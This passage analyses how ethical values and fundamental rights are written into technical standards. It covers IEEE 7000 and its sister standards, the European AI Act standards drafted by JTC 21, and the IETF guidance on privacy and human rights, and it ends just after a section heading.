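Most members agreed that they should not prescribe a single set of ethics for all circumstances, but they feared that companies would use overly open guidance for "ethical whitewashing". They compromised by combining binding guidance with tools for self-assessment. Their unresolved disagreement probably pushed them towards process requirements, because people can agree that a company should examine an ethical question and record its answer even if they disagree about what is right.

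### From a product idea to a ranked list of values

A company that follows IEEE 7000 starts by describing what the system will do, where, and for whom. It identifies the people the system affects, including those who don't use it, and checks whether the idea is legally, socially and environmentally feasible. This step works best for products with a known purpose. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) gives a nursing home care robot as a suitable example and warns that the method is less usable for a generic camera system or a computer chip.

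A specialist called a "Value Lead" guides the next steps. This person needs to know both moral philosophy and system development, but is not in charge of ethics, since managers and engineers share that responsibility. The project team and a broad group of stakeholders then consider three questions, which Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) set out in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*:

- Utilitarianism: which human, social, economic or other values would the system help or harm if many people used it?
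- Virtue ethics: what would it do to the character of the people affected in the long run?
- Duty ethics: which principles does the team consider so important that society should preserve them?

The standard encourages a further question if the local culture has its own ethical or spiritual tradition. When students answered such questions for a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, they found 54 ways the platform could harm a value and 63 values it could promote.

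The team groups the answers around "core values", which people want for their own sake. Each has several "value qualities" that show what it means in this product. With a voice assistant, for example, people may say that nobody should sell the recordings or record without permission, and both are qualities of privacy. Stakeholders rarely think of everything, so the team adds to their answers from the law and the philosophical literature. *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann, 2021) reports that this work produced 13 clusters of values in the telemedicine case.

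Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters by seven criteria, including whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the company would be using people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities. If the harms outweigh the benefits, Spiekermann thinks the company should not build the system.

She argues that a company should begin with the people concerned rather than a ready-made list of principles, because a list steers the discussion. In one exercise, students examined a system that would track older customers inside a fashion shop. Those who had read a list of values named privacy as the main ethical problem. Another group, without the list, visited the shop, talked to the customers, and concluded that the most important value was help from the staff. The exercise shows how much the result depends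 on whom a team asks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because only one group had met the customers.

A privacy lawyer would object that customers who want help have not given up their legal rights. The method deals with this by checking the ranking afterwards against the law and international agreements. Spiekermann wrote in 2021 that this check ensures that privacy ends up ranked above help. A year later, she and Winkler wrote that privacy might rank above help, or at least high enough for the system to comply. The later claim is more realistic, because managers who have met the legal minimum can still rank privacy low.

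### Privacy in a voice assistant, from value to test

The company next turns each value quality into an "ethical value requirement". It then identifies what could prevent it from meeting that requirement and designs a "control" against each threat. For products with higher risks, it also estimates the damage and likelihood of each threat and records the risk that remains. A document called the Value Register uses a numbered chain to link every control to the value it serves.

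The first three entries below follow an example that Spiekermann and Winkler give for privacy. The last three are invented to extend that example to a line an assessor could check.

| Stage | Entry for a voice assistant |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | Users can give consent easily, and laypeople can find and understand the information at once. |
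| Threat | The notice is so long that people accept it without knowing who will receive their recordings. |
| Control | The device shall play a spoken notice of no more than 20 seconds before it first records. |
| Test | After hearing the notice once, at least 45 of 50 adults without technical training shall correctly name who receives the recordings. |

The test has an object, a measure, a method and a pass mark. With a group of 50 people, a notice that 97% of the public would understand will pass almost every time, and one that only 80% would understand will fail about 95% of the time. If exactly 90% would understand it, two assessors with separate groups of 50 would reach different verdicts almost half the time. A larger group would make the test more reliable for notices close to the limit.

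Engineers cannot meet this requirement alone, because management must first be willing to tell customers plainly who gets the recordings. Some requirements need no software at all. For example, the shop with the tracking system would have to hire enough staff to answer customers' calls for help.

### A rule about the process, with no fixed result

The invented company set its own pass mark of 45 out of 50. A competitor could follow the same steps, set a pass mark of 25, rank privacy ninth out of 13 values, and still conform to IEEE 7000. Both companies must carry out and document the steps, but top management decides how much each value matters.

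The published text does not define what is ethical, and it states that using it "cannot guarantee" an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral choices of the people who apply it. Much of the philosophical material is in non-binding annexes, including those on ethical theories, typical values and control over AI systems.

Spiekermann has a good argument for leaving the result open. She compares how two voice assistants replied in 2017 to a user who felt sad. Amazon's Alexa offered sympathy, while the assistant from the Russian company Yandex replied in effect that nobody had promised life would be fun. An international committee has no obvious right to decide for every culture whether a machine should comfort people or toughen them up. The argument is weaker for legal rights. Parliaments and courts have already decided that employers may not discriminate, so an applicant rejected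 by a ranking tool gains little from the company's careful discussion of fairness.

IEEE 7000 leaves a company even more freedom than prEN 18283, the draft European standard on bias, because the company may choose which values to consider, though it must compare them with law and guidelines.

### Do moral theories make people notice more?

If the process works, its users should at least think of values and harms they would otherwise have missed. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) tested this in *The Power of Ethics* with 71 master's students in information systems. Spiekermann was evaluating a method she had helped write into the standard.

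Each student worked on one of three products: an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine platform. They first had about six hours of lectures on planning innovations and drew up a product roadmap, a plan of features based on technology, competitors and customers' needs. Some weeks later, after six hours of teaching on the three moral theories, they analysed the same product with each theory in turn. The 35 telemedicine students worked in 18 teams, so there were 54 sets of answers. Bednar and Spiekermann did not count an idea in the ethical analysis if the same person or team had already put it in the roadmap.

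| Average per person or team | Product roadmap | Three moral theories |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful effects named | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas connected to a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Groups of people affected | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Types of value covered | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The originality score is one minus the average share of participants who had the same idea. The roadmap ideas scored 0.30, meaning that 70% of participants came up with a typical one. The ideas from the ethical analysis scored 0.60, meaning that only 40% did.

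The values also differed in type. Technical values such as security and ease of use made up 62% of the value ideas in the roadmaps but only 5% in the ethical analyses. Values that concern individuals, such as control over one's life or free time, rose from 19% to 51%, and social values from 2% to 11%. The moral theories therefore seem better as an addition to ordinary planning than as a replacement for it. Even with the theories, hardly any students considered the environment, although they were planning electronic toys and AI services.

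The study's design probably made the difference look larger than it was. Every student did the roadmap first, so by the second task they knew the product better and had more training. The ethical task also had three exercises, while the roadmap had one. Its 17.8 new ideas average 5.9 per exercise, close to the roadmap's 5.4. Utilitarianism alone produced 9.3 new ideas, virtue ethics 5.9 and duty ethics 2.5, but the students always took them in that order and only new ideas counted, so duty ethics may have scored low because it came last.

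The instructions differed too. The ethical task required the students to write down harms as well as benefits, while the roadmap task asked for product ideas based on technology, competition and customers' needs, so it is not surprising that the roadmaps contained no harms. The experiment would have needed a third group, told to list everything that could go wrong but given no philosophy, to show how much the moral theories themselves contributed. Virtue ethics is the best candidate for a real contribution, because it accounted for 44 of the 47 virtues, such as patience and courage, that the students named. Few people would think that a telemedicine platform could make people seeking care less patient unless somebody asked about character.

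Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the fixed order and the use of students, and advise caution about the statistics. Spiekermann and Winkler are less careful, writing that the method detects ten times more harm than ordinary development. The published averages are ten harms and zero, so the ratio is undefined, and the comparison was with a student exercise, not a company's normal work.

A list of harms also changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. In her doctoral dissertation, Bednar found that participants remained optimistic about the technology they had analysed and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written down themselves. She calls this a bias in favour of innovation. The participants were students with no money at stake, so managers who have already promised investors a product may well be more inclined to set objections aside. This is a reason to give somebody outside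 the product team a say in what happens to the list.

### How testable the sister standards became

The other groups in the programme also had to choose between requiring a process and requiring a result, and some of them came closer to a testable requirement. IEEE 2089, on digital services for children, is part of the same effort, though its number is outside the 7000 series.

| Standard | Subject | What an assessor can check | What stays open |
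|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Whether the system has the features of a given level, for each audience | Which level is enough |
| IEEE 7003 | Bias in algorithms | Whether the organisation has identified the groups at risk and documented its assessment | How much bias is acceptable |
| IEEE 7014 | Emulated empathy | Whether the organisation has considered and recorded the ethical questions | Whether a particular use of emotions is acceptable |
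| IEEE 2089 | Services that children use | Whether the provider has steps for recognising child users and reducing risks to them | What is suitable for a given age |

IEEE 7001 is the most testable of the four because an assessor can ask a system for an explanation and see whether one appears. The standard defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five audiences. These are users, the general public, bodies that certify safety, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At the lower levels for users, they get written information and then interactive training. At higher levels, they can ask the system why it has just done something, and then what it would do in a given situation. At the top level, the system provides continuous explanations adapted to what the user needs to know.

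The drafters avoided having to set a pass mark by leaving the choice of level to whoever applies the standard. A hospital that buys a care robot can write "level 3 for users" into the contract, which turns an ethical principle into something the supplier either delivers or does not. This solution is unusually good, but it suits transparency better than fairness. Users usually benefit from more explanation, so the levels have a natural order, whereas the measures of fairness described earlier conflict with each other. The quality of the explanation also remains a matter of judgment.

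IEEE 7003 requires an organisation to examine its system for bias and keep a record, but sets no limit on bias. Koene and colleagues presented the project in 2018 as one of the efforts to make principles usable, and IEEE did not publish the standard until 2025. The record may be the most useful part for a lawyer, because it shows which groups a company considered and when.

The title of IEEE 2089 describes it as a framework based on the 5Rights Principles for Children, which had already been written by the 5Rights Foundation, the campaign group also active in JTC 21. Campaign groups rarely get such clear credit. CEN and CENELEC issued a version of the framework in 2023 as a workshop agreement, which participants in an open workshop approve without a vote of national bodies. The content is again mostly about process. A provider has to find out whether children use its service, consider their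 rights and offer terms that they can understand. An assessor can confirm that a company has produced a version of its terms for children, but two assessors may disagree on whether a ten-year-old would understand it.

By the end of 2025, IEEE had published no standards from its projects on facial analysis (P7013), personal AI agents for data (P7006), ethically driven nudging (P7008) or rating the trustworthiness of news sources (P7011). Volunteers draft the standards, so a project can fail because they lose interest. These subjects may also have been harder to standardize, since a group that rates news sources or decides when a robot may nudge people has to judge results and cannot easily limit itself to setting a procedure.

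IEEE has continued to start new projects. The current list of its Society for Social Implications of Technology Standards Committee includes P7017, on the design and governance of interaction between people and robots, and P7999, on building ethics oversight into an organisation's AI projects.

### Who has adopted IEEE 7000, and who uses it

In November 2022 ISO and IEC formally adopted the text as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 through a fast-track procedure for finished IEEE standards, so its philosophical content entered the international system without a new round of drafting. The Danish edition, Dansk Standard's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), came out the same month, and the British edition, BSI's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), followed in May 2023. A NATO report also has an entry for IEEE 7000. These steps made the standard easier to find and to cite in a contract,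 but a national body can adopt an international standard even if no company in the country uses it.

IEEE offers the PDF through a free access programme, so cost is not the obstacle. IEEE (2021) also aimed the standard's launch announcement at businesses, recommending the standard to organisations that wanted to reduce risk and strengthen their relationships with customers.

The applications that Spiekermann and Winkler describe come from their own research group. The most encouraging is Yoma, a platform of the UN children's agency UNICEF. Its chief technology officer estimated that the method would change how one designs a system by 80 to 85%, and said he would definitely use it again. This is attributed influence, as defined in the earlier discussion of measurement, and Spiekermann herself asked the questions. The estimate would be more convincing with a list of the system's features before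 and after the method was applied.

The telemedicine case was less successful. The company had already fixed its business purpose when the analysis began, and its management was reluctant to change course. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that companies should apply the method as early as possible.

The same two authors name other obstacles that may explain why companies hesitate:

- A company needs access to its suppliers' systems to check that they do not undermine its values, and may have to give up suppliers that refuse.
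- Applying the method to an existing product can mean rebuilding much of it.
- Investors have to accept that some money will go towards what is good for stakeholders.

In *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*, the Swiss software engineers Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer compared IEEE 7000 with agile practices. Three of the standard's five processes had no direct agile counterpart: describing the system's use, designing against risk, and managing transparency. They therefore built their own method on top of the standard, with two new practices and several adapted ones. One extends the "user story", the short sentence in which agile teams describe a feature. After the role, the feature and the benefit, the team adds which values the feature promotes and which values the team accepts will suffer.

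This extra line makes a team admit a trade-off, whereas Spiekermann and Winkler want companies to rank values without trading one against another. The Swiss version is probably closer to how developers decide. But a team could also use it to record that it accepts less privacy and then carry on, so a rights expert should ask who may approve such a line. Zimmermann and colleagues present their method as suggestions, not requirements. Their work is evidence that independent engineers took the standard seriously and found that they had to change it to fit their daily routine.

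Certification offers little help in counting users of IEEE 7000. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme assesses AI systems against its own criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias, so a company can hold that certificate without having followed IEEE 7000.

The spread of general-purpose AI has also made the standard harder to apply. It was written for chat systems with a specific task, such as giving medical advice or teaching a language. A company that releases a model for any purpose cannot describe its use or list the people it affects, as the first step requires. A hospital or school that builds a service on such a model can provide this information, but may be unable to inspect or change the model. The working group has no active projects, and IEEE has to review a standard only every ten years, so a revision need not come before 2031.

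An evaluator can judge the standard's effect better by using the Value Register than by counting adoptions. In a company that claims to use IEEE 7000, the evaluator can pick ten ethical value requirements from the register, use their numbers to trace them to the corresponding controls, and check whether the product on sale includes those controls. The evaluator can then check which controls the company had already planned or the law already required. If controls for seven of the ten requirements reached the product and the law already required five of those, the method can account for at most two.

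## Rights experts in the drafting and voting of Europe's AI standards

Companies can ignore IEEE 7000 because no law relies on it. The standards that JTC 21 is writing for the EU's AI Act will be harder to ignore, because a provider who follows one that is cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A sentence that a rights expert gets into one of these standards therefore matters more, but it is harder to show that the expert was the reason for it. The Act deals with fundamental rights and the Commission has reviewed every draft, so the standards would contain a good deal about rights even if no rights expert had joined the committee.

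### Where the rights content comes from

Much of it comes straight from the Act. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to consider whether their system could harm children or other vulnerable groups. Article 17 requires them to have a quality management system that includes procedures for testing, managing data and reporting serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A group made up entirely of engineers would have had to cover all this, because the Commission would have had good reason not to cite a standard that left it out.

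The Commission also makes its own demands. It first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025. According to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith's blog post on the quality management draft, the request calls for full coverage of Article 17, attention to international standards that are consistent with EU values and fundamental rights, and balanced representation of the interests concerned. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they complained mainly about detail, structure and scope, not about missing rights. Their review may still have helped people affected by AI systems, since a provider can meet a very general clause without changing anything. But where a clause became more precise after the review, the change may be due to the officials rather than to rights experts.

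Commission officials also see drafts before the public does. ETUC reported in February 2026 that JTC 21 had sent the Commission the draft on risk management before its public enquiry, and planned to do the same with the drafts on bias and datasets by 15 June. An official who notices a gap can ask the group to close it before any outside organisation has read the text. A later comparison of the enquiry draft with the published standard will not show that change.

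Rights experts can take credit for details in a standard that neither the Act nor the Commission asked for. Suppose a quality management standard contained this invented clause: "The provider shall give rejected job applicants a way to report suspected discrimination, and shall reply within 30 days." The Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to give applicants a way to report discrimination. If a trade unionist proposed the clause, and earlier drafts had nothing like it, she changed the rule. She would not have changed it by proposing only that providers report serious incidents, even if the group accepted her wording.

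Outsiders can't run this test on JTC 21's work because the comments and drafts are confidential. They can see scope statements, vote results and newsletters, which can rule out some claims of influence but rarely prove one.

### The quality management standard, EN 18286

EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard whose development outsiders can follow from start to finish. The dates come from Smith, ETUC and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

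| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Approval of the project |
| February 2025 | The Commission's review of all AI Act drafts |
| 30 October 2025 | Opening of the public enquiry |
| 22 January 2026 | Close of the enquiry, which the draft failed |
| 2–6 March 2026 | Meeting in London on disputed comments |
| 12 July 2026 | Adoption by CEN and CENELEC |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation in the Official Journal takes effect |

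The project followed the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001, which its AI Office signalled in May 2024. That rejection may have been the most important decision in the standard's history for the people AI systems affect, because "quality" in the European text, Smith explains, means compliance with the provider's obligations under the Act. Smith adds that the European text must not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as choosing from a list of controls, which ISO/IEC 42001 allows. That rule comes from the checklist for citation. Rights experts may have supported both changes, but the Commission's position is enough to explain them.

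At the public enquiry, the draft had too few national members in favour and too little support when votes were weighted by population, and it drew 1,288 comments, ETUC reported. Seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status, including ETUC, ANEC and Equinet, could comment but not vote, so it was national bodies that defeated the draft. The published accounts do not include which countries voted against it or why. Their reasons could have ranged from unclear definitions to the burden on small companies. Crediting a campaign group with the defeat would require evidence that a national body adopted the group's objections.

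The failure may still have helped commenters. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, CEN and CENELEC had agreed in October 2025 that urgent AI standards could skip the separate final vote after a positive enquiry. Because this draft failed its enquiry, national bodies had to vote again before adoption, which gave the drafters a strong reason to satisfy countries that had voted no.

The project's editor proposed a reply to each comment, and the London meeting dealt with requests to reconsider those replies. Discussing all 1,288 comments in five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each. The editor's proposals probably settled most comments, so an expert whose comment the editor turned down needed someone in the working group to contest the reply.

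Only one change between the enquiry draft and the published standard is publicly visible. ETUC described the draft as covering the "establishment, implementation, maintenance and continuous improvement" of a quality management system. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes the published standard as covering its "definition, implementation and maintenance". The phrase "continuous improvement" is typical of ISO management standards and does not appear in Article 17, so removing it brings the scope closer to the law. A discrimination lawyer might have preferred to keep it, because it would push a company to keep improving its checks. The standard's clauses may still require improvement, as a scope statement only describes what a document covers. The change could equally have come from a national body, the Commission or a company that wanted fewer duties.

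In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says that it and its experts contributed to the standard from the beginning and argued for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability. The announcement lists risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity among the matters the standard addresses, and the Act has provisions on all four. ANEC may well have made the standard's clauses on these matters clearer, but the announcement does not name a clause that changed. ANEC could make a stronger case by publishing its comments next to the final wording, as far as copyright rules allow.

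The citation gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants and follows EN 18286 in full must still show by other means that its data and its treatment of risk meet the Act.

### Risk management and the competence of ethicists

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and includes "explicit considerations of the needs for vulnerable people", according to ETUC. Article 9 of the Act already requires both, so rights experts can claim credit only for provisions that go further. For example, Article 9 requires the provider of a school admissions system to consider whether it could harm children. A clause requiring the provider to test the system separately on pupils with disabilities, and report the results, would add a duty that an assessor could check.

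The draft also contains methods for judging whether a provider's measures reduce risk to an acceptable level. Rights experts had the most to gain in this part of the draft, because the provider still sets the criteria for what is acceptable.

The scope of prEN 18228 was also changing, and a revised version was awaiting approval in February 2026. ETUC's description at the time mentioned possible impacts on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large". StandICT.eu gives a scope that excludes managing risks to organisations. If that is the revised wording, the group has moved the draft closer to the Act's idea of risk, and the Commission's influence is again the simplest explanation.

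Rights experts had more time to prepare for the risk management draft than for EN 18286, the quality management standard. On 3 February 2026, ANEC and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights held a webinar on the agency's report about assessing high-risk AI. The agency had interviewed providers and users of AI systems in areas such as education, employment and policing, as well as experts in those fields. The webinar was 12 days after the enquiry on EN 18286 closed, but the risk management draft had not yet gone out for comment. A lawyer who wants a stricter clause on recruitment software can now cite the agency's evidence.

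The strongest sign of ethicists' influence is EN 18274, a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. It sets out the knowledge, skills and attitudes the job requires, including a strong understanding of European values and fundamental rights. National bodies approved the draft with comments, and CEN and CENELEC published it in 2026. The AI Act does not require any company to employ an ethicist, so the law does not explain why the project exists. Ethicists have a professional interest in the standard, because employers may start to ask for people who meet it.

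EN 18274 sets requirements for people, so a company could hire an ethicist who meets all of them and then ignore their advice. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists related JTC 21 projects as of July 2026, including a technical report on impact assessment and fundamental rights, guidelines on tools for handling ethical issues, and guidance on training organisations in AI ethics. Judging by their titles and document types, none of these will bind the provider of an AI system either. Anyone who offers an ethicist a place in JTC 21 should check whether the project is meant for citation in the Official Journal, because an ethicist could write most of a document that isn't and leave the legal requirements unchanged.

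### What JTC 21 experts told Gornet

Gornet's (2025) doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, draws on interviews with members of JTC 21 and on participation in CEN-CENELEC's work. The interviews covered the drafting process, the Commission's supervision, the role of industry and whether the system needs reform.

Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, because their employers could pay for it. Academics and civil society experts were often frustrated, because they struggled to find the time and money for the work. The Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused the technical specialists, who were under pressure to produce good standards on time.

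Gornet, who analysed 436 earlier ethics charters, concludes that standards bodies write in general terms to avoid difficult choices about values, and that their standards end up repeating the charters' principles. Gornet thought that the "AI trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229, risked largely repeating existing ethical and legal requirements. A separate chapter on fairness standards similarly describes technical documents that have turned into ethics charters.

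Gornet finished the thesis in November 2024 and updated it in March 2025, before any of Europe's own drafts for the Act had reached public enquiry. The later drafts support the claim that committees avoid difficult choices, because the provider chooses the tolerance in the bias draft and the criteria for acceptable risk in prEN 18228.

The prediction that the standards would merely repeat the Act has held up less well. The Act does not tell providers to set an error tolerance before they test for bias, but the bias draft does. JTC 21 has also reorganised the trustworthiness framework, which in February 2026 covered logging, transparency and human oversight in a single part. By July each subject had its own part, matching Articles 12, 13 and 14 of the Act. The Commission probably prompted the split, since it had complained about the drafts' structure and scope. Separate parts make it easier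 to write specific requirements, although titles alone don't prove that the drafters have done so.

Committees leave limits open partly out of caution and partly because the checklist bans them from interpreting the law. That ban would have stopped even a committee made up entirely of rights experts from setting the limits.

Gornet recommends standards for particular sectors and uses, but JTC 21's main projects for the Act still apply to all sectors. ETUC reported a ballot at the international level on a new project to identify and treat bias in AI that healthcare organisations use. A patients' group could contribute more to such a project than to a general standard on bias, because it knows which wrong decisions do the most damage.

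### Should the Commission write the contested rules itself?

Yeung and Shaw argue that the Commission should write politically contested rules itself. Their case is strongest for questions such as how large a gap in selection rates a provider may accept. The answer determines how the burden of errors is divided between employers and applicants, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. Gornet points out that many choices about values are in fact made at the last stage, in technical standards that private bodies write and large multinationals significantly influence.

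Article 41 of the Act already gives the Commission the legal power to adopt common specifications. National officials would vote on the text in a committee, and providers who followed it would gain the same presumption of conformity as with a harmonised standard.

In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It values standardisation because the results reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and societal groups, and it leaves the technical content to the standards bodies. The Commission was worried about the delays but thought guidance could fill the gaps. It would reconsider common specifications if it found the finished standards inadequate.

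These are good reasons to let engineers decide how to measure an error rate, but much weaker reasons to let them decide which rate is acceptable, because the state of the art does not determine what is acceptable. The appeal to consensus is also weak here, since groups that cannot agree on a limit can reach consensus by leaving it out.

A stronger argument against Yeung and Shaw is that the Commission might not write stricter rules. It is open to political pressure, and in 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by more than a year. Rights experts would also lose their place in the drafting group, but they could use the EU's rules on access to documents, which do not apply directly to CEN and CENELEC.

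The two approaches can work together. The Commission could decide when a gap between groups requires a justification, and JTC 21 could specify how to calculate the gap and how many people to test. The Commission is already writing the questionnaire for assessing effects on fundamental rights. A campaign group that mainly wants a limit should therefore focus on lobbying the Commission, and use a seat on JTC 21 to press for good measurements and reports.

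### The deadline for the remaining standards

The Act's requirements will apply to most high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment, from 2 December 2027 and to the remaining high-risk systems from August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The Commission had first proposed making the start date depend on the availability of standards and other support, ETUC reported in December 2025.

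| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited, October 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In public enquiry from October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development, July 2026 |
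| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its public enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a standard would have to enter public enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be ready for 2 December 2027. A draft that passes its enquiry at the first attempt could move faster. Still, as the deadline approaches, a convenor can more easily argue that there is no time to discuss a disputed clause. Rights experts should settle their priorities early and not expect the group to work through a long list of demands.

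### Where a comment can still change a binding clause

| Stage | What a comment can achieve | Whose support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting in the working group | A new or rewritten clause | The working group |
| Commission's reading before the enquiry | Correction of a clause that falls short of the Act | A Commission official |
| Public enquiry | A changed clause | The editor, preferably with a national body behind the comment |
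| Request for reconsideration | Reversal of the editor's reply | The working group |
| Final vote | Rejection of the whole text | Several national bodies |
| Assessment for citation | Refusal to cite the standard | The Commission |
| After citation | Restriction or withdrawal of the citation | A member state or the European Parliament, then the Commission |

Experts can easily miss the chance to request reconsideration because the deadlines can be very short. For the part of prEN 18229 on logging, transparency and human oversight, the working group circulated the editor's answers in December 2025, accepted requests until 4 January and reviewed them on 7 and 9 January. A volunteer who took two weeks off at Christmas could have missed the deadline. For EN 18274, experts had four weeks from the editor's proposals to the deadline. An organisation with one expert on the committee can reduce this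 risk by asking the editor for the dates in advance and naming a substitute.

Outside comments reach the group through national bodies, whose timetables vary. The Slovenian edition of the quality management draft, SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 January 2026, three weeks before the European enquiry closed. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), came out on 20 February, and the German consultation ran until 20 April. By then the national bodies had rejected the draft and the London meeting was over. A comment sent to DIN in April might have influenced Germany's next vote, but it was too late for the European enquiry. One reader of Smith's post asked where people outside CEN could read the draft. Anyone who wants to comment should ask the national body for its deadline as soon as the European enquiry opens.

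ETUC has found that its formal rights add little at this stage. It can issue an official Opinion on a draft, but its slides for a January seminar, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), describe this right as "nice to have" with "limited teeth" and say that ETUC hardly uses it. National bodies cast the votes, and ETUC does not have an expert in each of the 34 member countries. A union or consumer group with limited staff should therefore focus on a few countries. If several large national bodies demand a clause during the enquiry, it is hard for the editor to refuse because the editor needs their votes later.

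The bias draft is now at the enquiry stage, which closes between late December 2026 and late January 2027 if it lasts the usual 12 weeks. Comments on the size of the test group, the upper limit on the tolerance or the duty to report all four fairness measures can still change binding clauses.

That time has passed for EN 18286. A rights group that finds a fault in the standard can ask a government or the European Parliament to raise a formal objection, which the European Commission lists among the safeguards for fundamental rights. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The objection has to show that the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover, so a group that wants more protection than the Act requires has to wait for the next revision.

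## Rights experts as reviewers of Internet standards

CEN and CENELEC keep their drafts confidential, so a rights expert who wants to change one needs a seat in the drafting group or help from someone who has one. The IETF and W3C put most of their drafts online, so rights experts can review them and write guidance for engineers without joining the group that drafts them. They have done this for more than a decade with Internet protocols, the rules computers use to exchange data.

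### Guidance on privacy and human rights

The IETF publishes both standards and informational documents as numbered Requests for Comments (RFCs). The guidance on privacy and human rights is informational, so engineers do not have to follow it.

*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (RFC 6973; Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) gives engineers a questionnaire for finding privacy problems while they design a protocol. Its seven authors included people from the Center for Democracy & Technology (a US campaign group), Nokia Siemens Networks, Skype and a German data protection authority. The questions cover the identifiers a protocol uses, who can see them, how long they last and what users can control. Under the questionnaire, designers should also explain why they chose any default settings that protect users less than other settings would.

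Cooper and colleagues tried their approach on "presence" services, which show your contacts whether you are online. They call the usual design nearly a worst case for privacy, because a server collects everyone's status and users cannot check who receives it. But the server also reports you as offline when your devices are off, and combines the status of your phone and your laptop. Removing it would break the service, but a lawyer could use the analysis to see which functions a more private design would have to replace.

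ten Oever and Cath (2017), in *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (RFC 8280), extended the approach from privacy to human rights in general. Ten Oever worked for ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression. The document came from a research group in the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research arm. Grover and ten Oever (2024), in *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (RFC 9620), updated the questions, which now cover about 20 topics, such as encryption, support for different scripts, accessibility and resistance to censorship. Each topic comes with a list of the rights it affects.

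The guidance does not cover how engineers should balance a right against speed or cost, because IETF protocols differ too much for general answers. The IETF requires its specifications to include a section on security, but not one on human rights. Even the security rule took time to have an effect, because for years many authors complied by writing that their document did not discuss security.

### How a reviewer examines a draft

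Anyone can review a draft, and the IRTF's *Human Rights Reviews*, a public collection of reviews, sets out the steps. Someone suggests a draft on the research group's mailing list. A reviewer answers the guideline questions for that draft, adds the analysis to the collection and sends it to the draft's authors and their working group. The suggested opening paragraph describes the review as an individual contribution that the reviewer hopes the authors will consider. An ISO committee, by contrast, must respond to every comment from a national body.

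Grover and ten Oever describe other methods that reviewers can combine with the questionnaire. They can read the draft closely for effects that the questions miss, interview its authors, talk to people affected by the protocol, or test software that already uses it. Interviewing an author also starts a discussion, so the review is more likely to get attention. Interviews with users reveal real harms, but tracing a harm to a single protocol is hard.

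Timing matters at the IETF as much as at ISO. Grover and ten Oever warn that reviews during Last Call, the final round of comments from the whole IETF, are less likely to lead to significant changes. By then, engineers may have spent years on the design and companies may already have shipped products that use it.

### One question applied to Internet addresses

One group of questions concerns identifiers. Grover and ten Oever illustrate it with IPv6, the current version of the Internet's addressing system. An IPv6 address usually has two halves, one for the network and one for the device. An early design derived the device half from the hardware number of the computer's network card. A laptop with the invented hardware number 00:1A:2B:3C:4D:5E would have the same device half, 021a:2bff:fe3c:4d5e, at home, in a clinic and at a trade union office. A website that learned the owner's name during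 a visit from home could recognise the laptop in the other two places.

Engineers also designed an alternative, a random device half that the computer replaces regularly.

| Guideline question | Address from the hardware number | Temporary random address |
|---|---|---|
| Does the identifier persist? | Yes, as long as the network card | No, the computer normally replaces it every day |
| Does it appear in several contexts? | Yes, on every network the laptop joins | No, each network gets a different one |
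| Can the user reset it without harm? | Not easily | Yes, the computer does so by itself |
| Can anyone besides the two endpoints see it? | Yes | Yes |

The temporary address is better on three of the four questions and no worse on the last, but it makes it harder for a network administrator to trace an infected computer. The questionnaire provides no way to judge whether the benefits outweigh this drawback. An assessor can at least test the result by connecting the laptop to two networks and comparing the addresses.

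The engineers found this problem without the guidance. Two of them, from IBM and Microsoft, published the specification for temporary addresses in January 2001, more than 16 years before RFC 8280. The question is more useful to people designing a new protocol who are about to give every device a permanent number.

### Why engineers made little use of the guidance

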